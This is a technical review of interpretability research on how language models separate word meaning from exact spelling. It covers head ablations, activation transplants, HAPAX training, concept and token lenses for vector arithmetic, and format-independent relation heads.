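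Feucht and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models, with tokens in place of letters. If the two kinds of induction head work independently, removing the token induction heads should make a model lose the exact wording of a text but keep its meaning, and removing the concept induction heads should leave it able to copy strings but not translate them. The analogy is imperfect because a stroke damages whatever tissue it reaches, while the researchers choose which heads to remove by their copying scores.

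### The vocabulary-list experiment

Each prompt contains a numbered list of ten words and then a second list with counterparts for the first nine. The second list stops after the number 10, so the model has to supply the last item. In one French prompt, the second list gives translations such as "dogs" for "chiens", and the model has to write "salmon" for the last word, "saumons".

Feucht and colleagues built translation prompts from five languages, and prompts for synonyms, antonyms, or the same English words in capitals or title case. Two other tasks require exact copying. In English copying, both lists contain the same English words, and in nonsense copying they contain the same random tokens, such as "any insp". They ran 1,024 prompts per task and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. They left out pairs of words that begin with the same token, because a model could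 get those right by copying.

They then mean-ablated the $k$ heads with the highest concept copying scores, or the $k$ with the highest token copying scores, at every token position. In Llama-2-7b, the two ablations had these effects:

| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accuracy falls | Largely intact |
| Synonyms | Accuracy falls | Largely intact |
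| Antonyms | Accuracy falls | Largely intact |
| Capitals and title case | Largely intact | Largely intact |
| English copying | Largely intact | Largely intact |
| Nonsense copying | Largely intact | Fails |

The size of the effect depends on $k$. Translation and nonsense copying differ most when $k$ is about 80, or 8% of the model's 1,024 heads. All results are relative to the intact model's accuracy on the same task. That accuracy was low for synonyms, so the synonym row is less informative than the others.

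The failure of nonsense copying is not surprising, because the researchers selected the token induction heads for copying random tokens. The loss of translation, synonyms and antonyms is more informative, because the concept copying score does not test any of these tasks.

Token induction heads may interfere with translation. When the model reaches "10." in the second list, a token induction head should raise the probability of "saumons", the French word that followed "10." in the first list. An intact model has to overcome this effect, which could help explain why translation still works without these heads.

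Feucht and colleagues conclude from the English copying results that either kind of head is enough for this task, but they removed only one group at a time. Removing both groups would test whether other heads can also copy. If these two kinds are the only heads that can, English copying should then fail.

Because the experiment scores only the first token, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model can produce the whole word. A model that started "salmon" correctly but finished it wrongly would still get credit.

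### Exceptions to the pattern

In all four models, removing concept induction heads hurt performance on tasks that depend on meaning much more than on tasks that depend on form. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved broadly like Llama-2-7b, though capitalization in Llama-3-8b seemed to rely on both kinds of head.

In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept induction heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because concept and token induction heads overlap more in this model. If so, removing the shared heads could account for the entire drop. Removing only heads that rank highly for concept copying but not for token copying would test this. If accuracy on nonsense copying still fell, the overlap could not explain it.

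Pythia-6.9b deviates in the other direction. Removing its token induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, while capitalization and English copying held up relatively well. This is odd because token induction heads copy exact text, so removing them should hurt English copying more than translation. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation beyond the possibility that Pythia's short training left the two kinds of copying partly merged. If so, models acquire the separation through enough training, and it isn't a consequence of the transformer design.

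In a smaller experiment with Llama-2-7b, using 256 prompts per task, removing concept induction heads damaged translation from French less when the French words were single tokens. The removal still affected translation and exact copying differently for these words, but the difference was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

Feucht and colleagues propose that token induction heads can help with meaning when a word is only one token long, since its next token is also its last. Another possible explanation is the way heads were selected for ablation. The concept copying score uses only names with at least two tokens, so it could miss heads that specialize in the meaning of single-token words. The ablation would leave these heads in place, and they would continue to support translation.

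### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The researchers gave each model a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice and had it begin a third copy, to see what it would write without its token induction heads. In the sentence, the narrator says he has reread, with some pleasure, his comments on a poet's lines and has often caught himself borrowing the poet's light. Intact Llama-2-7b copied the sentence exactly. With 32 token induction heads removed, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". It also left out the mention of pleasure but otherwise kept the meaning.

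OLMo-2-7b changed the meaning more. In its version, the narrator has reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Pythia-6.9b started with the comments but then had the narrator find them generally true and agree with them, which isn't in the original. With only 16 heads removed and a longer opening to continue, Pythia copied nearly the whole sentence.

The researchers also tried a short Python program that uses a loop to collect every second item of a list. Llama-3-8b rewrote the loop as a one-line list comprehension, and it was the only one of the four models whose altered program was still equivalent to the original. Llama-2-7b also wrote a list comprehension, but its version loops over the contents of nested lists and uses a variable that the new line never defines.

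These examples resemble deep dyslexia, but the researchers don't report how often the models paraphrase. They chose 32 heads because removing that many produced paraphrases without stopping the models from copying altogether, so the effect depends on how many heads they remove. It would also be useful to remove 32 random heads, because a generally weakened model might lose the exact wording before the gist even if the missing heads had no special role in copying.

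With 32 token induction heads removed, the models also copied English words less well in free generation than in the vocabulary-list test. After a prompt containing the same list of English words twice, Llama-3-8b reproduced the words without their numbers, Llama-2-7b wrote sentences containing several of them, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none. In the vocabulary-list test, the prompt already includes nine items of the second list and the model only needs to begin the tenth, so the remaining heads may be able to continue a copy that is well under way but not start one.

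### Moving a word between languages

Removing heads shows that a task depends on them, but not what information they carry. To find out, Feucht and colleagues adapted a method from Clément Dumas and colleagues and transplanted the outputs of concept induction heads between two translation prompts. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a new word to translate.

1. The model reads a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the researchers save the outputs of the top concept induction heads at the last token.
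2. The model then reads a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and the researchers replace the same heads' outputs at its last token with the saved ones.
3. The model writes ten tokens, and they repeat the replacement for each new token.

Llama-2-7b often wrote "child" in Chinese, taking the meaning from the first prompt and the language from the second. It might have written something in Spanish or Italian if the heads carried the exact text of the word, and it should have written the Japanese word's Italian translation if they carried only an instruction to translate into Italian. The intervention worked best with about 80 heads, the same number at which translation and nonsense copying differed most in the ablation experiment.

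Feucht and colleagues conclude that these heads carry meanings that the model can express in several languages. The result is much stronger evidence about meaning than the concept copying score. A spelling-based explanation is possible but more complicated, because the later layers would have to receive a Spanish string and translate it into Chinese even though the second prompt contains no examples of translation from Spanish.

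However, the transferred meaning may be tied to a particular language. The heads could carry something close to the English word "child", which later layers express in Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that representations of meaning may lean towards English in some tasks.

The scoring was also generous. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or if an accepted translation contained it. This makes it easier to find the right Chinese word in a longer response, but it can also credit an answer that is only part of a word.

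### Changing the language without the meaning

Translation also requires information about which language to write in. Function vector heads appear to provide this kind of information. For instance, inserting their outputs from a series of antonym examples into a new context can make a model produce antonyms there.

Removing function vector heads damages translation, much as removing concept induction heads does, so we can't tell from the ablations alone whether a model has lost its representation of the word's meaning or of the task. The two groups also overlap. Head 14.1 ranks first in both groups in Llama-2-7b, and Llama-3-8b also has one head that ranks first in both. Ablating the top concept induction heads in these models therefore always removes the strongest function vector head too. Repeating the vocabulary-list experiment without removing that head would show how much of the damage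 is due to its task signal.

Transplants separate the two roles better. The researchers took the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt and inserted them into a German-to-Russian prompt. The model then tended to translate the German word into English instead of Russian. The output language changed but the word's meaning stayed the same, which is the reverse of what happened with the concept induction heads.

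The result depends on the languages. Transplanting function vector heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt did not make the model produce Italian. Feucht and colleagues found that concept transplants worked worst for the set of languages where function vector transplants worked best. The shared head might explain this. If transplanting the concept induction heads also brings in an instruction to write English, the model may express the right meaning in the wrong language, which counts as a failure. Leaving the shared head out of the transplant would test this explanation.

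### Training without a reward for copying

Researchers can also weaken one kind of copying during training, before a model relies on it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, introduced a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss at every position $j$ in the set

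$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\text{ for some } i<j\,\}$$

Under this training method, if a pair of neighbouring tokens has occurred earlier in the context, the model gets no training signal for predicting the second token when the pair occurs again. A standard induction head could help at these positions. The method masked 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one normally and one with HAPAX. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. The smaller amount of training signal did not explain this drop. After 5,000 steps, a control model with the same number of masked positions, chosen at random, copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for normal training and 13.3% for HAPAX.

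A stricter version also masked positions where both tokens of an earlier pair were merely similar to the current ones, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It masked 52.5% of the training tokens. The researchers tested all three models with five examples in each prompt:

| Task | Normal training | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English, average of eight languages | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
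| Synonyms | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Antonyms | 0.7% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Putting a whole word in capitals | 78.2% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| Choosing the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% |

The models with less copying were slightly better at translation, synonyms and antonyms. But a model that gets 6% of translations right can barely translate. The results show that these early abilities can develop without strong token copying, but they don't show whether a capable translator needs it.

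Across all 34 tasks whose answers required more than copying, average accuracy was 20.6% with normal training and 19.5% with HAPAX. Some of the normal model's correct answers came from copying, because tasks with few possible answers often showed the right one in an example. When the researchers excluded examples that showed the right answer, the normal model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%. On sentiment classification, the normal model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

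HAPAX also changed the attention heads. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80% at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Şahin and colleagues report that concept induction heads and function vector heads still developed. Some of OLMo-2-7b's concept induction heads first copied single tokens, and this stage may be common in normal training, but concept induction heads don't seem to need a large set of strong token induction heads to develop from.

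The method also removes some of the training signal for concept induction heads. Suppose "waxwing" appears a second time, after a different word. HAPAX ignores the loss on "ax" and "wing", which a concept induction head could also help predict. It keeps the loss on "w", because "w" has not followed the new preceding word before. The model therefore still benefits from recognizing that the text is about to mention the waxwing again, but not from completing the word.

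Some prefix matching survived even though HAPAX doesn't directly reward it. Şahin and colleagues suspect that models learn to record the previous token for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads then use this record. They tested this by inserting the output of an early layer from a partly trained normal model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is still far below the score of a working induction head, but it suggests that some heads start with a slight tendency to match prefixes.

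### Giving copying its own module

*Copy-Paste Language Models* takes the opposite approach and gives a model a dedicated component for copying. This copy head sits next to the usual output layer and assigns a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$ to every earlier position $\tau$. It then adds up the weights of all positions that contain the same token:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t:\,x_\tau=v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

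The model's final prediction mixes the copy head's distribution with the ordinary one, and the model learns when to use each. The copy head can only predict tokens that already occur in the text, so it could copy "saumons" from a French list but could not produce "salmon" unless that word had also appeared. The positions it copies from can still depend on meaning, because it computes their weights from the model's final hidden states.

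Models with the copy-head component copied better and developed fewer induction heads. In one test, a random sequence was followed by a copy of itself, for a total of 2,048 tokens. The ordinary model with full attention predicted the second half worse than uniform guessing would have, while the copy-head model predicted it almost perfectly. This fits the idea that token copying is a separable function that another component can take over.

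The improvements in general performance probably have a different cause. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers blocked the training signal from the copy head to the rest of the model. The copy head also did not improve models that read individual bytes, which have a much smaller vocabulary. The researchers therefore attribute the gains mainly to a better training signal. They don't test translation or look for concept induction heads. Switching off the copy head in a trained model would be a useful comparison to the ablations in *The Dual-Route Model*. The model might start to paraphrase if the rest of it could still carry meaning.

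### Tests in other models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the vocabulary-list experiment in models released since 2025. Boguraev and colleagues reused the induction heads from Llama-2-7b but examined only where those heads attend. The closest test in other models is in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), whose models include OLMo-2-1B, released in 2025.

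Their prompts introduce a technician as "he" and then mention a customer as "she". The model must choose a pronoun for the technician in a final sentence. Trinley and colleagues treat retrieving the pronoun linked to the technician as concept-level copying and repeating the most recent pronoun as token-level copying. They used 50 examples to find heads for each kind of copying and another 50 to test what happened when they set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token. For concept-level copying, the results were:

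| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |

A few heads clearly matter in four of the six models. The effect is small in Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama-3.1-8B the chosen heads were no more important than random ones.

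The results for token-level copying are less consistent. Removing 72 heads from OLMo-2-1B reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, but removing 72 random heads also reduced it by 0.22. Removing 61 heads from OLMo-2-13B made little difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, and accuracy also rose in Llama-3.1-8B. Trinley and colleagues attribute these increases to competition, in which copying the latest pronoun normally interferes with finding the right one.

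These experiments support a distinction between two ways of retrieving a pronoun, but they don't replicate the distinction between copying tokens and copying whole words. All the pronouns are single tokens, and the "concept" is a link between a person and a pronoun. Trinley and colleagues also selected their heads with a different test from the one in *The Dual-Route Model*, so these may not be the heads that paper's test would select.

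*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed one to ten induction heads and compared repetition tasks based on surface patterns with ones based on meaning. The results suggest that models can compensate for losing some induction heads when the repetition is based on meaning. The paper didn't test a separate group of concept induction heads, so its results apply only to removing token induction heads.

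Even without any ablation, distance in a long text impairs search by meaning much more than search by exact word. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that models can find a distant passage if it shares a distinctive word with the question, but usually not if the question only describes what the passage is about. Success with descriptions fell from 95% close to the question to 0–16% at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens away, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. This result concerns how a model finds a passage, whereas the vocabulary-list experiment and the transplants mainly concern what its heads copy.

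## Whether meaning and spelling occupy different directions

A head's OV matrix determines what the head copies, so researchers can use the weights of the two kinds of induction head to examine any hidden state. If concept induction heads copy a word's meaning but not its spelling, multiplying a state by their OV matrices should extract the meaning. Feucht and colleagues call the matrix they build from these heads the concept lens, and the one from token induction heads the token lens.

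### How the lenses work

If an attention head gave all its attention to the last token of "cardinals", it would write $W_O W_V x$ into the residual stream, where $x$ is the hidden state at that token. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, derives the lens from this case. If several heads did the same, their outputs would add up, and adding the outputs gives the same result as adding the matrices first and multiplying once. The concept lens is therefore

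$$L_{C_k} = \sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} W_O^{(l,h)}\, W_V^{(l,h)}$$

where $C_k$ contains the $k$ heads with the highest concept copying scores. The token lens $L_{T_k}$ is the same sum over the top token induction heads. Both use $k = 80$, the number at which translation and nonsense copying differed most in the ablation experiment.

The 80 heads are in different layers, and when the model runs, each receives the state from its own layer. The lens applies all of them to a single state, so its output is not a vector that the model computes anywhere. Feucht and colleagues sum across layers because this worked well in earlier research on function vectors. It may have worked because the middle layers represent information in similar ways. Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled examples, so it can't memorize which capital belongs to which country.

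Feucht and colleagues applied the concept lens to "inals", the last token of "cardinals", at every layer of Llama-2-7b and decoded the results with the logit lens. The decoded tokens related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. Unlike the "black hole" experiments, this one kept the word's tokens, "card" and "inals", the same in every prompt, so the difference must come from the surrounding text.

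However, three prompts only illustrate the effect. Attention can also carry information about a text's topic into the state of any word in it, so the lens might produce religious tokens at "inals" in a report from the Vatican even if the state there did not encode the meaning of "cardinals". Applying the lens to an unrelated word in the same prompts, such as "yesterday", would show how much of the readout comes from the topic.

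### How a first letter can spoil an analogy

A larger test uses word-vector arithmetic. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a method that learns one fixed vector for each word, and reported that relations between words often appear as differences between vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If hidden states work the same way, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should give "Beijing".

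Feucht pictures the states of such words as points on a "semantic plane" that also differ in height along a "first letter axis". A made-up example with three coordinates shows why this could be a problem. The first represents the country a word relates to, the second is 1 for capitals and 0 for countries, and the third is the position in the alphabet of the word's first letter.

| Word | Country | Capital | First letter | Distance from (2, 1, −3) |
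|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Beijing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10.2 |

Athens minus Greece plus China gives (2, 1, −3). The first two coordinates match Beijing, but the letter coordinate is −3, which stands for no letter. This error is large enough to make Athens the nearest word. Without the letter coordinate, the result matches Beijing exactly.

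Shrinking the letter coordinate, without deleting it, is enough to get the right answer. Multiplying it by a factor $s$ changes the distance to Beijing to $5s$ and the distance to Athens to $\sqrt{4+16s^2}$, so Beijing is nearer for any $s$ below two-thirds. A lens can therefore fix the analogy by scaling spelling down somewhat, even if it keeps all the spelling information.

### What the lenses do for real words

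For *Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-2-7b with the 14 relations from the original word2vec research and further relations from research on function vectors. For two pairs of words $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ with the same relation, such as (Athens, Greece) and (Beijing, China), they computed

$$L a - L b + L b'$$

and checked whether $La'$ was nearer to the result than any other word in the task. Each word's vector was its last token's hidden state at a given layer, because words like "Athens" ("Ath" and "ens") have no single token embedding.

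A word on its own can be ambiguous, so the researchers put the same prefix before every word in a task. Place names followed "She travelled to", currencies followed "You will have to pay in", and most grammar tasks used "Here is a random word in English:". Without a prefix, accuracy was much lower for currencies, perhaps because the word "real" alone doesn't suggest Brazilian money. Accuracy was slightly higher without a prefix for common capitals and for pairs like "Brazil" and "Brazilian".

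They compared four choices of $L$: no transformation, the concept lens, the token lens, and the sum of the OV matrices of all heads in the model. On analogies like the one with Athens and Beijing, the concept lens was 80% accurate, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. For capitals, the arithmetic did about as well as the model itself did when given five examples in a prompt and asked for the next answer.

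The best choice depended on the relation:

| Relation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Greece, Athens | Concept lens best |
| Family members | uncle, aunt | Concept lens best |
| Present participles | code, coding | Token lens best, about 80% compared with about 30% for raw states |
| Plural nouns | cow, cows | Both lenses work |
| Verbs with an added "s" | search, searches | Only the token lens works |
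| Adverbs | amazing, amazingly | Neither lens beats the sum of all heads |
| Comparatives | big, bigger | Neither lens beats the sum of all heads |
| Superlatives | great, greatest | Neither lens beats the sum of all heads |

The contrast between capitals and participles is the strongest part of this evidence. Both lenses combine 80 OV matrices from the same model. If combining any 80 of these matrices improved the arithmetic, for instance by reducing a few huge activation values, one lens should not do better than the other on capitals and worse on participles. The researchers also selected the heads for copying names and random tokens, without reference to capitals or verb forms. A baseline with 80 randomly chosen heads would still be useful, because the all-heads sum combines 1,024 matrices and may differ from the lenses for that reason alone.

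Plural nouns fit the distinction, since adding an "s" changes both the spelling and how many things the word refers to. Feucht and colleagues suggest that "searches" works only with the token lens because its ending marks grammatical agreement and adds little meaning. The three exceptions are harder to explain. "Bigger" differs from "big" in both meaning and spelling, so each lens may weaken half of the relevant information, but "cows" also differs from "cow" in both ways, and both lenses work for it.

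Some relations can't form parallelograms in any space. If adding one vector turned "possible" into "impossible" and adding it again turned "impossible" back into "possible", that vector would have to be zero. Relations in which many words share one answer are also a problem. "Remember" and "run" both start with R, so adding the same vector to each could give R only if the two words had the same vector. *Vector Arithmetic* reports in its introduction that the token lens identifies first letters much more accurately than raw states do, but its appendix lists a first-letter task among the failures. Both can be true if the token lens's accuracy is higher than that of raw states but still low.

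When the arithmetic failed on grammar tasks, the nearest word was often one of the three used in the calculation. Tests of word vectors often exclude those words from the search, which would hide such errors. One possible reason for the errors is that the result of $a - b + b'$ differs from $b'$ by exactly $a - b$. If $a - b$ and $a' - b'$ have equal length, the result is closer to the right answer, $a'$, than to $b'$ only when the two differences point within 60 degrees of each other. So "code" minus "coding" plus "dancing" could fail to give "dance" if the difference between the two forms varies too much from verb to verb. This condition also means high accuracy doesn't require exact parallelograms.

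### Full rank and the word "subspace"

Feucht and colleagues describe the lenses as ways to work within concept and token subspaces. A subspace in the strict sense is a set of directions that contains only some of the space. Whether a matrix restricts a state to such a set can be seen from its singular value decomposition,

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The lens measures how far the state extends along each direction $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. Its rank is the number of non-zero singular values. A single OV matrix in Llama-2-7b has a rank of at most 128, the width of one head. But the ranks of 80 heads can add up to as much as 10,240, which is more than the state's 4,096 dimensions, and the researchers found that both lenses have full rank.

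The concept lens is a full-rank matrix, so inverting it could in principle recover the original state from its output, including everything the state contained about spelling. The lens only makes some directions more prominent than others. Feucht acknowledges that it therefore can't be projecting onto a true subspace, which contradicts the original picture of a semantic plane.

To find out how many directions the arithmetic requires, Feucht and colleagues kept only the $r$ largest singular values and set the rest to zero, varying $r$ at the best layer for each task. They could reduce $r$ from 4,096 to 256 without lowering accuracy, so the other 3,840 directions were not necessary for these analogies. Accuracy did not rise either, so those directions caused no noticeable interference once the lens had scaled them down.

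This supports the claim that a projection onto 256 directions, chosen from the weights of a few heads, is enough for arithmetic on certain relations, which is a weaker claim than the word "subspace" suggests. Random directions may work about as well, because projecting vectors from 4,096 dimensions onto 256 random ones typically changes the distances between them by only about 4%, apart from a uniform rescaling, and this often leaves the nearest neighbour the same. The researchers also report that performance held when they truncated the all-heads matrix. Comparing the 256 strongest directions of each lens with 256 random ones would show whether the strongest ones work better.

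The rank test also can't show that meaning and spelling occupy disjoint sets of directions. In the toy example, one lens could multiply the letter coordinate by 0.1 and leave the other two unchanged, while a second lens could shrink those two by the same factor and leave the letter coordinate unchanged. The first would solve the analogy about capitals, and the second would be much better at telling words apart by first letter. Yet both would have full rank and read the same three directions.

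Even when each real lens is cut to 256 directions, the two sets of directions could still coincide partly or completely. Some overlap is likely, because a few heads rank highly for both kinds of copying, so both sums include their OV matrices. Comparing the directions $v_i$ that the truncated lenses read would measure the overlap. If the two sets were random, a vector in the span of one would on average have about 6% of its squared length in the span of the other, so even a low overlap would need to be compared with that baseline. The directions $u_i$ need a separate comparison, because two lenses can read the same part of a state and write it to different directions.

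### Arithmetic in other models

Vector arithmetic may work in a few directions in other models as well. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, studied six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model prompts with five example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and found the 30 principal components of its hidden states, the directions along which the states vary most. For each component, they then tried to predict the answer's coordinate $a$ from those of the question word $q$ and the separator $s$, the colon between the two:

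$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

For the three best components in each model and task, this equation explained 65–99% of the variation in $a$, compared with at most 2% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

These high values may not reflect the relation between the words. The question word, separator and answer are close together in the prompt, so a component that tracks position would also make them predictable from each other. Shuffling the answers would remove that predictability too.

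In four of the models, Lee and Vijayan also changed the last separator's state in five layers, along either the three best or the three worst components. With changes of equal size, three models gave a different answer in 96–100% of trials for the best components and in 1–25% for the worst. Google's Gemma 3 27B changed its answer about 70% of the time on two tasks, but only 9% on the third. The models' answers therefore depend on the best components in most cases, though this could be true even if the models don't carry out the arithmetic. Lee and Vijayan didn't divide the components into ones for meaning and ones for spelling, so their results help show whether a few directions are enough, but not whether meaning and spelling occupy different ones.

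### Whether distance reflects use

The analogy test relies on distances between vectors. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, give a reason to be cautious about this kind of evidence. They checked whether replacing a hidden state with a distant one changes a model's output more than replacing it with a close one. In SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, two open models from 2025, they replaced the state at one position with a state from another position at the same layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the output changed. They used 7,961 pairs per layer.

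| Measure of distance between the two states | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Angle between the vectors (cosine distance) | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Distance along the curved surface on which states lie | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Difference between logit lens readings | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Difference between LexFrame[1] readings | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the change in the output, averaged over layers, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. No direct measure of distance between states had a correlation above 0.28.

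LexFrame[1] does much better because it runs each state through the model's own remaining layers. The state can attend to earlier positions, but those positions no longer exchange information with each other. The readings are therefore close to the model's real output, and the high correlation is unsurprising. The low correlations for ordinary distances matter more here. Gu and colleagues explain them by finding that the directions that change a token's logit fastest lie almost entirely outside the directions in which states vary most. Two states can therefore be far apart mainly in ways that later layers don't use, or close together and still lead to different predictions.

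They did not test distance after applying the concept lens, which may do better because the lens weights directions by how strongly certain heads read them. But the lens is also the same in every context, and Gu and colleagues prove a limit for any method that assigns each token one fixed direction per layer. At mid-depth, the average cosine similarity between such directions and the ones the model uses can't exceed 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B. This affects the "cardinals" readout, since its last step applies the same unembedding at every layer. The readable words are still informative, but there may also be meanings that this step doesn't show.

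The limit matters less when the lens is used to describe what heads copy, because an OV matrix is the same in every context and only the later use of its output varies. Gu and colleagues also measure what a state contributes to the next-token prediction, whereas the induction heads copy information for use at later positions.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model itself may use this arithmetic. They cite Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), who found that MLPs in later layers of GPT-2 Medium can output a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when the model adds it. Feucht and colleagues speculate that this vector may be the same as Athens minus Greece under the concept lens, since it appears in middle to late layers, after concept induction. A first check would be to compare the two vectors within one model. A stronger check would be to add the lens's vector to the state for "Poland"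 and see whether the model outputs "Warsaw", because this would test whether later layers respond to the difference that the analogy test measures.

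## Evidence from methods that do not start from copying

The lenses and the ablations begin with heads that Feucht and colleagues chose because they copy. If models separate meaning from spelling, researchers should also find that separation with methods that do not start from copying. Some compare head outputs or hidden states across prompts that express the same thing in different forms. Others train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

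### Heads that group prompts by relation

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for attention heads whose output depends on the relation a prompt illustrates but not on the prompt's format. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple, fruit), causes (rain, wet), translation, past tense and plurals. For each relation, they made 50 prompts in each of three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language such as French, and English multiple-choice questions. They call relations such as antonymy "concepts", whereas concept-level information in this report is the meaning of a word such as "hot".

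To score a head, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience:

1. They run all 1,050 prompts and record the head's output $v_i$ for each prompt $i$.
2. They compute the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in total.
3. They set $s_{ij}$ to 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ illustrate the same relation, in whatever format, and to 0 otherwise.
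4. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists of numbers:

$$\text{score} = \rho\big(\cos(v_i, v_j),\, s_{ij}\big)$$

A head scores high if it produces similar outputs for an English list of antonyms and a multiple-choice question about antonyms, and low if its outputs depend mainly on whether the prompt is a word list or a multiple-choice question.

The researchers also ranked the heads by their effect on the answer. They broke the relation in a prompt by mismatching its examples ("house, cold" and "eagle, small"), replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. This is how researchers find function vector heads. The two rankings have few of their top heads in common:

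| Model | Heads in total | Shared among the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Opiełka and colleagues describe the two groups as disjoint, which is true of the top five heads in every model. Among the top 100, however, the overlap is about three to seven times what two unrelated rankings would produce, so a head that ranks in the top 100 on one measure is more likely than average to do so on the other.

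Summing the outputs of the top heads gives a function vector or a concept vector for each prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from prompts of the same format type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but their average similarity within a format type was still 0.55, so they also retain some format information.

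### Steering with the two kinds of vector

To see what the vectors do to an answer, the researchers gave the model three examples of one relation, two examples of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. Models usually continue with the translation. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the first token of the French word a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector to the hidden state at the last token. The table lists the tokens that gained the most, in percentage points:

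| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors carried the format along with the relation, since "su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet" and the multiple-choice answers began with a bracket. The concept vectors favoured "sweet" each time. In a further test, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, so the language must have come from the prompt being completed.

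The "salty" example is favourable because the researchers tuned the strength of the vectors and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Over all the relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

Activation patching within one format might favour heads specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched Llama-3.1-70B between formats, in all six combinations. In each combination, the five most effective heads included one to four of the original function vector heads and none of the top five concept vector heads. In these models, the heads that encode a relation independently of format are mostly not the ones that drive the answer. The researchers suggest that these format-independent heads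 might detect the relation for other heads to act on, or might be a backup that the model rarely needs.

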